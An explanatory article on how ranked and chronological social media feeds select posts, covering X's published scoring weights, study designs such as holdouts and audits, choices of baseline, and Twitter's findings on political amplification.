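# Chronological and Algorithmic Feeds: Measuring How Much an Optimizer Shapes What People See

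## How ranked feeds and chronological feeds choose posts

A social network's feed is the scrolling list of posts a user sees on opening the app. The accounts a user follows often publish more than the user will read, and strangers publish millions more posts, so the network has to choose which posts to show. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts the user follows, newest first. A ranked feed, often called an algorithmic feed, selects and orders posts using a model's predictions about the user.

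The software behind a ranked feed is a recommender system, which *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) defines as an algorithm that picks which items from a large set to show a user. It is also an optimizer, meaning a system that someone has trained or tuned to raise a measured quantity, called its objective. Social networks build this objective mostly from engagement, meaning recorded reactions to posts, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and viewing time.

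A user's exposure is the set of posts that appear on their screen. Researchers can give similar people different feeds and compare what each group sees to measure how much the optimizer, rather than people's choice of whom to follow, shapes exposure. It is harder to measure whether these differences affect what people think or do.

### A ranked feed, step by step

X, formerly Twitter, has published the most detailed public account of a large ranked feed, its For You feed. X (2026) describes how it builds the feed in notes published with its code and updated in May, and in August the company added the numbers it uses to score posts. The software builds a new feed each time a user requests one.

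The ranked feed starts by gathering candidate posts. One component holds recent posts from the accounts the user follows, and another searches posts by everyone else. For that search, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, and a second turns each post into a list of the same length. The search keeps the posts whose lists best match the user's. According to Antipov's (2026) Russian account of the August release, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, this cuts millions of posts to a small sample.

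A first round of filters then removes duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked or muted accounts or containing muted words. (A second round, after the ranking, takes out deleted posts, spam and violent material.)

A transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies chatbots, then uses the user's record of likes, replies and other reactions to estimate the probability that they will respond to each remaining post in various ways. The May notes list fifteen possible responses. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo, lingering on the post or following its author. The four negative responses are tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

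Those probabilities have to become a single number before the software can sort by it. X multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + … and so on for every action.

In the August release, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, concludes from these weights that the system mainly optimizes for shares and that likes are now a minor signal.

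In this example, two posts are candidates for the top place in one user's feed. The probabilities are invented, but the weights for likes and reposts are X's from August.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a repost | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| B: a complaint about parking charges | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.235 | 0.075 |

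The complaint comes first with X's reply weight of 5, but the photo comes first if the weight is lowered to 1. The order changes at a weight of about 2.8. The user, the posts and the predictions stay the same, and this user is four times as likely to like the photo as the complaint.

The negative weights are much larger: −43.2 for "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. The report weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received. X's developers added this correction on 14 August, which Antipov relays, after some readers concluded that one report cancelled out 468 likes. On average, the predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so a small weight would have no effect. If the model gave the parking complaint a 1 in 2,000 chance of a report,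 its score would fall by 0.117, to 0.118, and the photo would rank above it even at X's own reply weight.

After computing the sum, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account that posted it. It also lowers the scores of an author's second and later posts so that one account cannot fill the feed. Finally, it moves similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat.

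### What the model learns and what people set

X says it has removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system, which fairly describes the predictions but not the feed as a whole. The transformer found patterns in past behavior, such as people who like holiday photos liking similar posts, without anyone at X writing rules for them. But people chose which actions the model should predict and how much each one counts. They also chose the 0.75 discount, the 48-hour limit, and a boost that lifts some new posts by accounts with few followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

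So a ranked feed can change in two ways. Retraining the model changes its predictions, possibly in ways no one intended. Changing a weight is a deliberate change to what the system is for. The two are not fully separable, because the model learns from reactions to posts that earlier versions of the ranking showed people, so old weights affect new predictions.

Some hand-set rules have little to do with predicted engagement. When Twitter first released its code in 2023, CSMaP, a research center on social media and politics at New York University, published an observation that paying for a subscription could double a post's score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. Doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its exposure, because a post that was already first gains nothing and one far down the list may stay out of sight.

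The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research center at Columbia University, warned in 2023 that platforms also change the weights frequently, and X's recent releases support this. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, reports that the "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August 2026, −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. One person's reading of the code deserves some caution, but the first two changes are increases in size of exactly ten percent, which looks much more like manual adjustment than a model fitting a number to data. The weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months.

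The predictions that X is developing also change. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was building models to better predict how long people view posts and whether they finish reading them. A measurement of "the X algorithm" therefore applies only to the weeks of data collection.

### The chronological feed and the user's controls

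A chronological feed uses no predictions or weights. The user decides what can appear by following, unfollowing and muting accounts, and authors decide the order by when they post. Someone who posts twenty times a day takes up twenty places, which is one reason such a feed is not neutral.

In a ranked feed, the list of follows matters less. It supplies some of the candidate posts and is one of many clues to the user's interests. Many of the other clues come from clicks and pauses, which users often don't intend as signals. For example, the system may treat staring at a car crash as interest in seeing it. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, the company's description of how Instagram ranks posts from followed accounts, lists among the system's predictions how long a person will spend on a post, whether they will turn on a video's sound, and how likely the first post is to keep them in the feed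 for the rest of the session.

Instagram's users can object to what they are shown by hiding a post, tapping "not interested", or blocking suggestions that contain certain words. Since June 2026 they have also been able to edit the list of topics that the system has inferred for their main feed, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*. Mosseri (2023), who runs Instagram, writes in *Instagram Ranking Explained* that the app also surveys people on whether a post was worth their time and uses the answers to improve its recommendations. It is less clear how well any of these controls work. Axios' *Clean your feed* (2026) advises X users to tap "not interested" on unwanted posts but adds that people report mixed results.

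### From one feed to two

Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. By late 2009, an algorithm selected the posts in the default view, and a separate "Live Feed" showed everything in chronological order. Twitter introduced a ranked timeline in February 2016, and Instagram announced its own a month later.

Many users disliked the change, and the chronological feed came back as an option. Twitter added a button for switching to the latest posts in 2018, and in 2022 Instagram added a Following view and Facebook added a tab for newest-first posts. Companies and users have still clashed over which feed should be the default. In January 2023 Twitter began opening on the For You tab for everyone. It reversed this after an outcry, and Fortune (2023) reported that the site would open on whichever tab the user had open when they last left. X still describes the tabs that way on its help page.

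Ranked feeds at first mostly reordered posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow, but later they began adding posts from other accounts. By April 2023, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the share of AI-recommended content in Instagram's main feed at about 40 percent, according to Social Media Today. Facebook's feed also adds posts from Pages and groups that the user may not follow, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one therefore now combines the effects of how posts are ordered and which sources they come from.

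Instagram's documents from June 2026 describe separate systems for posts from followed accounts and posts from strangers. For followed accounts, the system gathers all available posts, removes those that break the rules, and uses a lightweight model to pick roughly 700. It then uses larger sets of predictions to score about 500 of these for relevance and shows them in order of score, with some balancing of content types. For strangers' posts, Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists predictions about clicks and scrolling, as well as an estimate of how informative a post is, which comes entirely from a large language model. Meta publishes no weights for either system, so outsiders can't tell how much each prediction counts.

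X has published more, but irregularly. It released code in 2023 and promised to keep it current. When X released a new version in January 2026, Social Media Today noted that it had never kept that promise. X released further versions in May and August.

Instagram still offers a newest-first view called Following, which Mosseri described in 2023 as the last 30 days of posts from followed accounts. X also has a Following timeline, and a 2024 version of X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations* presents it as the choice for people who want posts that are not personalized. By March 2026, Axios found, that tab opened by default on the "most popular" posts from followed accounts, and users had to select "recent" to get the newest first. Telling study volunteers to use Following on X gave them a chronological feed in 2023 but may not in 2026.

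### Audits, experiments and natural experiments

People who choose a chronological feed differ from people who don't. For example, they may follow the news more closely or trust the company less. If the two groups hold different opinions, the feed may not be the cause.

Random assignment avoids this problem. A computer randomly decides who gets which feed. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so a later difference too large to be explained by chance is an effect of the feed. A study that assigns people this way is a randomized experiment, whether the platform changes the feeds itself or outside researchers pay volunteers to stick to one tab. The Facebook and Instagram study of the 2020 US election is an example.

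A holdout is a group of users whom a platform randomly selects and keeps off a feature so that it can measure the feature's effect. A holdout can last for years. Twitter kept one when it introduced ranking in 2016.

In an audit, researchers record what a system delivers and compare it with some standard. They may run sock-puppet accounts, which imitate users and log what they are shown, or ask real users to share their feeds. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, wants outsiders to audit the ranking code as well. Researchers can learn how the scoring works by reading the code, but they still have to look at actual feeds to find out what people see. An audit by itself measures exposure and cannot show whether people changed their minds.

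A natural experiment is a change that nobody made for research but that still separates comparable exposed and unexposed groups. A law that forces a platform to alter its feed in one country but not in its neighbor might qualify. The main difficulty is making sure the groups are comparable. Twitter's reversal of January 2023 reached the website before it reached phones, so one could compare website users with phone users, but the two groups may differ, and many people use both.

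Most well-known feed studies are randomized experiments, a stronger design than natural experiments, although writers sometimes use "natural experiment" for any study of real users on a real platform. Comparisons of whole networks, such as Mastodon against X, usually have neither random assignment nor an outside event to separate the groups. People chose their network, probably for reasons related to what the researchers want to measure.

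## Choosing the question and the baseline

A user deciding whether to switch from For You to Following and a legislator considering a ban on ranked feeds both want to know how much the algorithm matters, but they need different measurements. The user wants to know how switching would change what they see right away, given the accounts they already follow and the posts that already exist. Over months, a ban would also change whom people follow and what they post.

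Either way, the answer depends on a baseline, the alternative feed that researchers compare with the ranked one. Amplification is how much more exposure a post, account or group gets in the ranked feed than in the baseline. Researchers often give it as a ratio, so 2 means twice the exposure and 0.5 means half.

### Three routes from ranking to exposure

Ranking changes exposure most directly by determining which of the posts available at a given moment people see, and in what order. It also changes whom people follow. Users find new accounts through strangers' posts in a ranked feed, and once they follow one, its posts appear in their chronological feed too. Lum and Lazovich (2023), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm*, point out that search results and account suggestions, which have their own ranking models, also affect whom people follow. Finally, ranking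 changes what gets posted, because people notice which posts do well and write more like them, or stop posting.

Exposure is therefore a function of three things:

exposure = E(ranking, follows, supply)

F1 and S1 are the follows and posts that exist today on a network that has ranked its feed for years, and F0 and S0 are those that would exist if the feed had always been chronological. The three effects below then add up to the total effect.

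| Route | What to compute | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | E(ranked, F1, S1) − E(chronological, F1, S1) | One user's two feeds at the same moment |
| Follows | E(chronological, F1, S1) − E(chronological, F0, S1) | Newest-first feeds built from the follow lists of people randomly assigned to ranked or chronological feeds months earlier |
| Supply | E(chronological, F0, S1) − E(chronological, F0, S0) | Posts from similar communities with and without ranking, shown newest first to people with the same follows |
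| Total | E(ranked, F1, S1) − E(chronological, F0, S0) | Whole communities with and without ranking, after follows and posts have had time to adjust |

Selection is the easiest to measure. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. The user, the follows and the supply of tweets were the same for both sets, so the differences came from selection.

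Repeated visits complicate this. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an audit of X, had each account browse both feeds. It warns of spillovers, in which an account's activity in one feed may update the platform's model of that account's preferences and so change what the other feed shows.

Some researchers hold even the wording of posts constant. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text in the custom feeds of Bluesky, a network where users can build and share feeds of their own. In 33 percent of the matched sets, a feed returned one copy and left out another. The gap barely shrank when the researchers kept only copies posted within 30 minutes of each other. It was strongly related to whether the feed had returned the author's posts before, which suggests that selection favors established authors as well as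 certain kinds of content. (Authors with a history on a feed may differ in other ways, so this is a correlation.)

Measuring the follow route takes time. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned users to the chronological or ranked feed for seven weeks, long enough for the ranked feed to change whom some of them followed. Researchers can also test account suggestions separately. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit in which some sock-puppet accounts built their networks with Twitter's "Who to Follow" suggestions and others built theirs without them.

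The effect on supply, meaning what authors post, is the hardest to measure because assigning individual readers to different feeds barely changes it. An author with ten thousand followers has no reason to write differently when a few hundred of them move to a chronological feed. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which reports an experiment that re-ranked people's feeds, predicts larger effects if a platform adopted the experiment's algorithms, partly because journalists and politicians would adapt their posts. Comparisons with networks such as Mastodon come closer to measuring this effect.

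Even a years-long holdout misses most of the supply effect, meaning the effect of ranking on what people post. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a baseline of nearly two million accounts that Twitter kept on a chronological feed. Those users could come to follow different accounts from everyone else, but the posts they read were written by people whose audience mainly had ranked feeds.

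### One ranked feed against two baselines

In this invented example, a user follows a news outlet that posts 40 times a day, an activist who posts 8 times and a friend who posts twice. Over ten days, the ranked feed shows the user 60 posts, with 12 from the outlet, 30 from the activist and 18 from the friend. In a chronological feed, each account's share of exposure would on average equal its share of the posts published.

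| | Ranked share | Chronological share | Amplification | Equal share per account | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News outlet | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 33.3% | 0.6 |
| Activist | 50% | 16% | 3.1 | 33.3% | 1.5 |
| Friend | 30% | 4% | 7.5 | 33.3% | 0.9 |

Against the chronological feed, the ranking amplifies the friend 7.5 times. Against equal shares, it slightly demotes the friend. The ranked feed is the same in both comparisons. The findings about the outlet and the activist are sturdier, since the outlet loses and the activist gains under either baseline. (The X audit subtracts one from the ratio and reports percentages, so its authors would put the friend at +650 percent or −10 percent.)

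A formula from Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, shows how the two baselines are related. They model the chance that a post on a user's screen comes from a given account as

share = (posts^γ × weight) ÷ (the sum of posts^γ × weight over all accounts)

where the weight is how strongly the ranking favors that account for that user, and γ (gamma) sets how much posting often pays. With equal weights and γ = 1, each account gets its share of the posts, which is the chronological baseline. With equal weights and γ = 0, each account gets the same share however much it posts. So the chronological baseline treats posts as equals, and the other treats accounts as equals.

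The example's ranked shares fit γ = 1 with weights of 1 for the outlet, 12.5 for the activist and 30 for the friend. The friend's weight matches the counts. The user saw 18 of the friend's 20 posts and 12 of the outlet's 400, so a post by the friend was 30 times as likely to appear as one by the outlet.

Pisani and colleagues fitted their model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. The fitted γ was below 1, so posting more brought more exposure, but less than proportionally. They had no record of what users saw and inferred it from retweets, so their result is only an estimate of the ranking.

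They also simulated a switch to a chronological feed. Users' retweets spread more evenly over the accounts they already engaged with, and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more. The simulation holds posts and relationships between accounts fixed, so it covers only selection.

### Why a chronological feed is not a neutral zero

The chronological feed is a convenient baseline because it is easy to explain and many platforms offer it. It is also close to what the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large platforms, which must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. But it still distributes attention in a particular way, so it is not a neutral baseline.

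A chronological feed automatically rewards frequent posting, because each new post puts the account back on top. *RedQueen* (2016) formally defines the position of an account's latest post as the number of posts that others have published since. *RedQueen* is an algorithm for deciding when to post, so people can game a chronological feed too.

The choice of baseline affects findings about news. Efstratiou and colleagues reanalyzed the February 2023 Twitter data and counted how many of 376 participants had each account in their feeds. The Associated Press appeared in 52 of the chronological feeds and 12 of the ranked ones, and the New York Times appeared in 56 and 23. A chronological feed favors accounts that post often, which helps outlets that publish all day the most, so the baseline probably explains part of the drop. It is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because accounts that posted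 more external links also lost more exposure, and news outlets post a lot of links.

The chronological baseline also depends on when people post and log in. *Scheduling Broadcasts in a Network of Timelines* (2016) models a follower who logs in, reads down from the newest post and stops at some depth. The user in the invented example reads six posts a day. If the 50 daily posts arrive evenly around the clock, the newest six cover about three hours. If the user opens the app once a day, at 8 p.m., a friend who posts at breakfast and lunch never appears, and the denominator of that friend's amplification is zero. A friend who posts at 7:30 p.m. takes one of the six places, or 17 percent, and amplification drops from 7.5 to 1.8. The 4 percent in the table is an average over login times, so researchers need to average over many visits or many users.

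The real feeds behaved similarly. In the preprint of the Twitter study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), the median tweet in the chronological timelines was 92 minutes old. According to the preprint, spam can also get into the chronological timeline more easily than into the ranked one. A ranking that only filtered out spam would therefore appear to amplify everyone else.

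A less visible problem is that the chronological feed depends on follows users made while their feed was ranked. Lum and Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts whose interests come from the same distribution. In every round, each account posts and each user sees the posts closest to their interests, except that a few favored accounts get an artificial boost. Users have a 5 percent chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, Lum and Lazovich compare the favored accounts' exposure in the ranked feed and in a chronological one.

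The boost was present throughout, but however large it was, the measured amplification was about 1, which means no amplification. The favored accounts had already gained so many followers that they dominated the chronological feed too. If the earlier rounds had been fair, a large boost would have produced a measured amplification of about 4. Real people choose whom to follow more carefully than these simulated users, so the size of the error doesn't predict the error on any actual network. The direction of the error is still convincing. A chronological baseline hides any advantage that ranking has already turned into followers.

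The example of the invented activist shows how much of ranking's effect a comparison of today's two feeds can miss. Suppose the user discovered the activist through the ranked feed, and the activist went from 4 posts a day to 8 after noticing that ranking brought in readers. Without ranking, this user would never have seen the activist, so the total effect is 50 percentage points. Comparing today's two feeds finds only 34 of those points (50 minus 16).

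The other 16 points come from the follow and the extra posts together, and how they divide depends on which change comes first. If the follow comes first, while the activist still posts 4 times a day, it adds 4 posts out of 46, or 8.7 points, and the extra posts add the remaining 7.3. If the extra posts come first, they add nothing because the user doesn't follow the activist yet, and the follow then adds all 16. Anyone who reports separate effects for follows and supply should say which order they used.

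Reposts also let ranking influence chronological feeds. Efstratiou and colleagues found that about two in five accounts in participants' chronological feeds were accounts they did not follow, which appeared because someone they did follow had retweeted them. Some of those retweeters had presumably found the posts in their own ranked feeds.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as chronological. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that on Facebook this means deciding whether to include posts from groups the user has joined, or posts that friends have commented on. For YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless.

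### Other baselines

A feed that gives each followed account equal weight removes the reward for posting more often. Bluesky users have had one since 2023, when the programmer Max Bittker built the feed described in *Friendship Feed* (2023). It shuffles the user's mutual follows and shows one random post from each person's latest five. One user found posts from people who posted so rarely, once every few weeks, that the user hadn't known they were active.

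This baseline suits questions about whether ranking reflects people's choice of whom to follow. Efstratiou and colleagues used a version of it as a check, calculating how many left-leaning and right-leaning accounts each group of participants would see if accounts appeared in proportion to the follow lists. Right-leaning accounts appeared about 105 percent more often than expected in Democrats' ranked feeds and 13 percent more often in Republicans', while left-leaning accounts appeared less often than expected in both. The chronological comparison also showed a rightward tilt, so the tilt in those weeks of 2023 does not depend on which of these two baselines is used.

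An equal-weight baseline has its own bias. Someone who follows a news agency and a cousin may well want more posts from the agency, and an author with two accounts gets two shares. The baseline also starts from the same inherited follows as the chronological feed.

Random order is an attractive baseline because it ignores both posting time and the user's past clicks. If the computer draws from all the posts by followed accounts, the expected shares are the same as in the chronological feed (80, 16 and 4 percent in the example), so it corrects for timing but not for volume. If it draws from the candidates that a platform has already picked for ranking, it can favor authors whom the platform picked more often. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), written by researchers at Twitter, gives an example with ten users and ten authors. Each user has four candidate posts and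 looks only at the top one. The ranking gives every author exactly one view. One author, J, is among the candidates for all ten users, usually in last place. Shuffling the candidates gives J a one-in-four chance of the top spot with each user, or 2.5 views on average, while six of the other authors drop to 0.75.

Random order is also hard to use on live users for long. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes random recommendations as a way to break a system's dependence on its own past data, but concludes that they would reduce quality unacceptably. People who find a feed useless may leave, and then the experiment measures the effect of a bad feed.

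A stated-preference ranking puts first what users say they want to see. Baselines built on follows capture this only partly, because a user can choose an account but usually can't choose only its calmer posts. If a ranked feed shows angrier posts than a chronological one, Milli and colleagues argue, the user may prefer the angry posts from those accounts. They therefore asked participants whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one collected for the study, and built a third timeline from the tweets each person valued most. But the researchers could choose only among tweets that had already reached the top of one of the two existing timelines, so a post that the user would have loved but neither feed put near the top could not appear. Survey answers may also partly reflect what people think they ought to want.

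The last alternative is an earlier version of the same algorithm. It keeps the feed usable and fits the decision a company's engineers face about whether to ship a change. KGI's *Better Feeds*, a report by an expert group convened at Georgetown University, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false one. It recommends that platforms run holdouts of 12 months or more and publish the results. Such a holdout could show what X's repeated increases in the "not interested" weight did, but not whether ranking as a whole favors some group, because both versions may favor it equally, which would make the difference zero. Stray and colleagues mention a standard textbook algorithm as another reference point, which would at least stay the same from year to year.

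Some questions are better answered without a baseline. For posts inciting violence, Lum and Lazovich suggest counting how many people see them, regardless of what another feed would have shown. *Lecture II* (2024), a philosophical lecture on the distribution of attention, also questions whether anyone can identify the right baseline and proposes an absolute scale from zero to one. Counts and shares can move in opposite directions. If ranking leads people to scroll through twice as many posts, a group whose share of the feed falls by a third still gets a third more views.

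## Measuring amplification with a control group kept by the platform

A platform can compare two feeds better than anyone else because it can log what appears on every screen. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Ferenc Huszár and five colleagues, most of them at Twitter, used the control group that the company kept on a chronological feed to find out which politicians and news outlets gained from ranking.

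### Twitter's holdout

In June 2016 Twitter randomly picked 1 percent of accounts worldwide for the holdout and another 4 percent as a comparison group, which got the ranked timeline like nearly everyone else. Twitter assigned accounts opened later in the same way. In the second quarter of 2020 Twitter had about 186 million daily users, so the holdout contained roughly 1.9 million and the comparison group 7.4 million.

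Holdout users saw tweets and retweets from the accounts they followed. Other algorithms still picked their search results, trends, notifications and account suggestions, so the comparison covers only the home timeline. In the ranked group, phone users could switch to the latest tweets, though the app switched them back after a period of inactivity. Huszár and colleagues still counted these people as ranked users, so their result is an intention-to-treat effect, the difference between the groups as assigned, regardless of whether everyone kept to the assignment. Dropping the switchers would have undone the randomization, because people who look for that setting are probably unusual, but keeping them makes the measured gap a little smaller.

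The political part of the study covers 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. A country qualified if it had at least 100,000 holdout accounts and good public records of its legislators' accounts. India and Brazil were excluded because they lacked such records, and Sweden because it had too few holdout accounts. The researchers counted original tweets, replies and quote tweets, but left out plain retweets because several legislators may retweet the same post. They counted only viewers in the legislator's own country.

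### From reach to amplification

The reach of a set of tweets is the number of different accounts that see at least one of them on a given day. A tweet counts as seen if at least half of it stays on the screen for half a second. Amplification is then

amplification = ((ranked reach + 1) ÷ (4 × chronological reach + 4) − 1) × 100%

The 4 accounts for the ranked group being four times as large as the control group. The added constants prevent division by zero. The researchers calculated this value for each day and averaged the results.

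Suppose that a party's tweets reach 5,000 holdout users and 30,000 ranked users on one day (both figures are invented). With equal treatment, the tweets would have reached 20,000 ranked users. The formula gives 30,001 ÷ 20,004 − 1, or 50 percent, so a ranked user was one and a half times as likely as a holdout user to see the party's tweets. Zero percent means equal reach, and 100 percent means that ranked users were twice as likely to see them.

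The constants make no difference in that example, but they do for little-known accounts. If nobody in either group sees a politician's tweets, the formula gives −75 percent. With 10 viewers in the holdout and 40 in the ranked group, which is exactly equal treatment, it gives −7 percent. Anyone reusing the formula for such accounts can fix this by adding 4 to the numerator as well as the denominator.

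A more important limitation is that reach counts a user who sees one tweet from a party the same as a user who sees twenty, so amplification measured this way can rise while the party's share of the feed falls. Amplification also has a ceiling. If 40 percent of chronological users already see a party on a given day, ranking can't amplify it by more than 150 percent, because at that point every user would see it. The formula also divides by the number of accounts assigned to each group, including those that never logged in that day, so if people with chronological feeds open the app less often, every author's amplification goes up. Comparing two parties is safer than relying on either party's figure alone.

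### Parties and their members

Every party's tweets reached more people in the ranked feed, in some cases more than three times as many. To compare left and right, the researchers used the largest mainstream party on each side.

| Country | Left or center-left | Right or center-right | Which gained more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Liberals | Conservatives | Right |
| United Kingdom | Labour | Conservatives | Right |
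| United States | Democrats | Republicans | Right |
| Japan | Constitutional Democrats | Liberal Democrats | Right |
| France | Socialists | Republicans | Right |
| Spain | Socialists | People's Party | Right |
| Germany | Social Democrats | Christian Democrats | No significant difference |

The effect was strongest in Canada, where amplification was 43 percent for the Liberals and 167 percent for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 112 percent for Labour and 176 percent for the Conservatives. Ranking multiplied the Canadian Conservatives' reach by 2.67 and the Liberals' by 1.43, so the Conservatives' multiple was 87 percent larger. The British Conservatives' multiple was 30 percent larger than Labour's.

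Prime ministers and their rivals attract very large audiences, so Huszár and colleagues repeated the British and Canadian analyses without leading members of the government and opposition, and found the same pattern. Being in power doesn't explain the pattern either, since the Conservatives were governing in Britain and in opposition in Canada. Ranking mostly amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Vox in Spain, the AfD in Germany and La France Insoumise, less than moderate parties in the same country.

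The partisan gap disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians one at a time. Some had amplification of up to 400 percent and others were below zero, but a politician's amplification had no statistically significant link to their party in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada.

Both results can be true because politicians in the same party share audiences. In another invented example, two parties have two members each. Every member reaches 100 of every 1,000 chronological users and 200 of every 1,000 ranked users, so all four have an amplification of 100 percent.

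| | Chronological users who see both members | Ranked users who see both members | Party's chronological reach | Party's ranked reach | Party's amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 50 | 50 | 150 | 350 | 133% |
| Party B | 50 | 150 | 150 | 250 | 67% |

Ranking took Party A's members to different people and Party B's members to largely the same people. There is a second reason why the two measures can disagree. A party leader with millions of followers dominates the party's total, but counts as one politician among hundreds in the individual comparison. (The researchers reduced this by recalculating the party figures many times with random selections of members.)

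The party figure is relevant to someone worried that voters hear more from one side, while the individual figures are relevant to a politician who suspects that the ranking penalizes members of their party. However, failing to find a link between party membership and individual amplification does not establish that there is none.

### News outlets by slant

For American news, the researchers took tweets from any user that linked to an outlet's political coverage and measured their reach in the United States from 15 April to 15 August 2020. AllSides and Ad Fontes Media supplied ratings of each outlet's slant. The AllSides ratings covered about 100 million tweets and the Ad Fontes ratings about 89 million.

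Under the AllSides ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones. It amplified the partisan left by 12 percent and the partisan right slightly more. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, it amplified the partisan left least, by 10.5 percent. The other categories differed little, though neutral outlets also gained less than the rest.

These gaps are much smaller than those between parties. This may be partly because reach has a ceiling, as many people see at least one link to a left-leaning outlet every day whichever feed they have. Outlets within a category also differed. AllSides rates both Vox and BuzzFeed as left, but Vox's amplification was 16 percent and BuzzFeed's was −2 percent. Fox News and the New York Post raised the amplification of their categories, while Breitbart, which Ad Fontes rates further right than either, lowered that of its category.

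The result also depends on who labels the outlets. AllSides puts the New York Post on the right, while Ad Fontes calls it neutral and tends to place left-leaning outlets closer to the center. A tweet that links to a Fox News article to mock it still counts as exposure for Fox News. The evidence for a rightward skew is thin for news, though it is fairly strong for parties.

### Why a skew does not reveal intent

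Huszár and colleagues could not explain why the right gained more and left the question to later work, though they cite research suggesting that parties use Twitter differently. The ranking models learned from the topic of a tweet, whether it had an image, how people had reacted to the author's earlier tweets, and how often the reader had engaged with that author, any of which could differ by party.

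Suppose conservative politicians' tweets draw more replies, many of them from angry opponents. A model that favors tweets likely to get replies would amplify conservatives even if nobody at Twitter had thought about parties. An engineer who secretly added a bonus for conservatives could produce exactly the same ratio. To tell these two causes apart, an investigator would need the code and weights, the company's internal records, or experiments that change one signal at a time. Whatever the cause, a company that has measured a skew and leaves it in place is choosing to keep it. Equal ratios wouldn't rule out a deliberate boost either, because the boost could cancel out an accidental disadvantage.

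The researchers offer daily reach totals for news outlets and amplification figures for parties on request. Outsiders can use these to redo the main charts, but not to check the underlying logs of who saw which tweets. Several Twitter departments, including public policy and investor relations, had to approve the paper before publication, although the researchers report that none asked for changes at that stage.

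Access to those logs nevertheless makes the study valuable. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of American politicians' tweets from 2007 to 2019, had no view counts, so its authors could not separate how people reacted to posts from how many people saw them. They also warn that the algorithm of the 2016 election may have been substantially different from the one Huszár's team measured in 2020. The 2020 measurements may likewise not describe X, because they predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company in 2022. Later studies of X have also found a rightward tilt, but they measured a different system under a different owner.

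### Spillover from ranked users to the holdout

Random assignment makes the two groups alike, but it doesn't isolate them from each other. When users with ranked feeds retweet what the model has shown them, those tweets also reach their followers in the holdout group. This effect of one group's treatment on people in the other is called spillover, and it breaks the usual assumption that one person's assignment doesn't affect anyone else's outcome.

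A legislator considering a ban therefore can't learn from the holdout what a network without any ranking would look like. The invented figures below give the percentage of users who would see a party's tweets on such a network, and the percentage who see them in each of today's two groups.

| | Nobody has ranking | Holdout users today | Ranked users today | Measured amplification | Increase over a network without ranking |
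|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked users retweet the party more | 10% | 15% | 30% | 100% | 200% |
| Ranked users retweet its rivals more | 10% | 8% | 12% | 50% | 20% |

In the first row, ranking has made the party more popular, which raises its reach in the holdout too, so the measured gap is too small. In the second, retweets of other posts have displaced the party's posts in chronological feeds, so the gap is too large. Nobody can observe the values in the "nobody has ranking" column while nearly everyone has ranking.

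Huszár and colleagues expect the first kind of spillover to dominate and say that their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. That seems reasonable for the overall size of amplification, since posts that do well in ranked feeds usually collect retweets. But the gap between left and right could be overstated or understated if one party's supporters retweet more than the other's, because spillover would then shrink that party's measured amplification more. The researchers chose not to apply statistical corrections for spillover because none guarantees an unbiased answer in so complicated a system.

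### Facebook's tests without ranking

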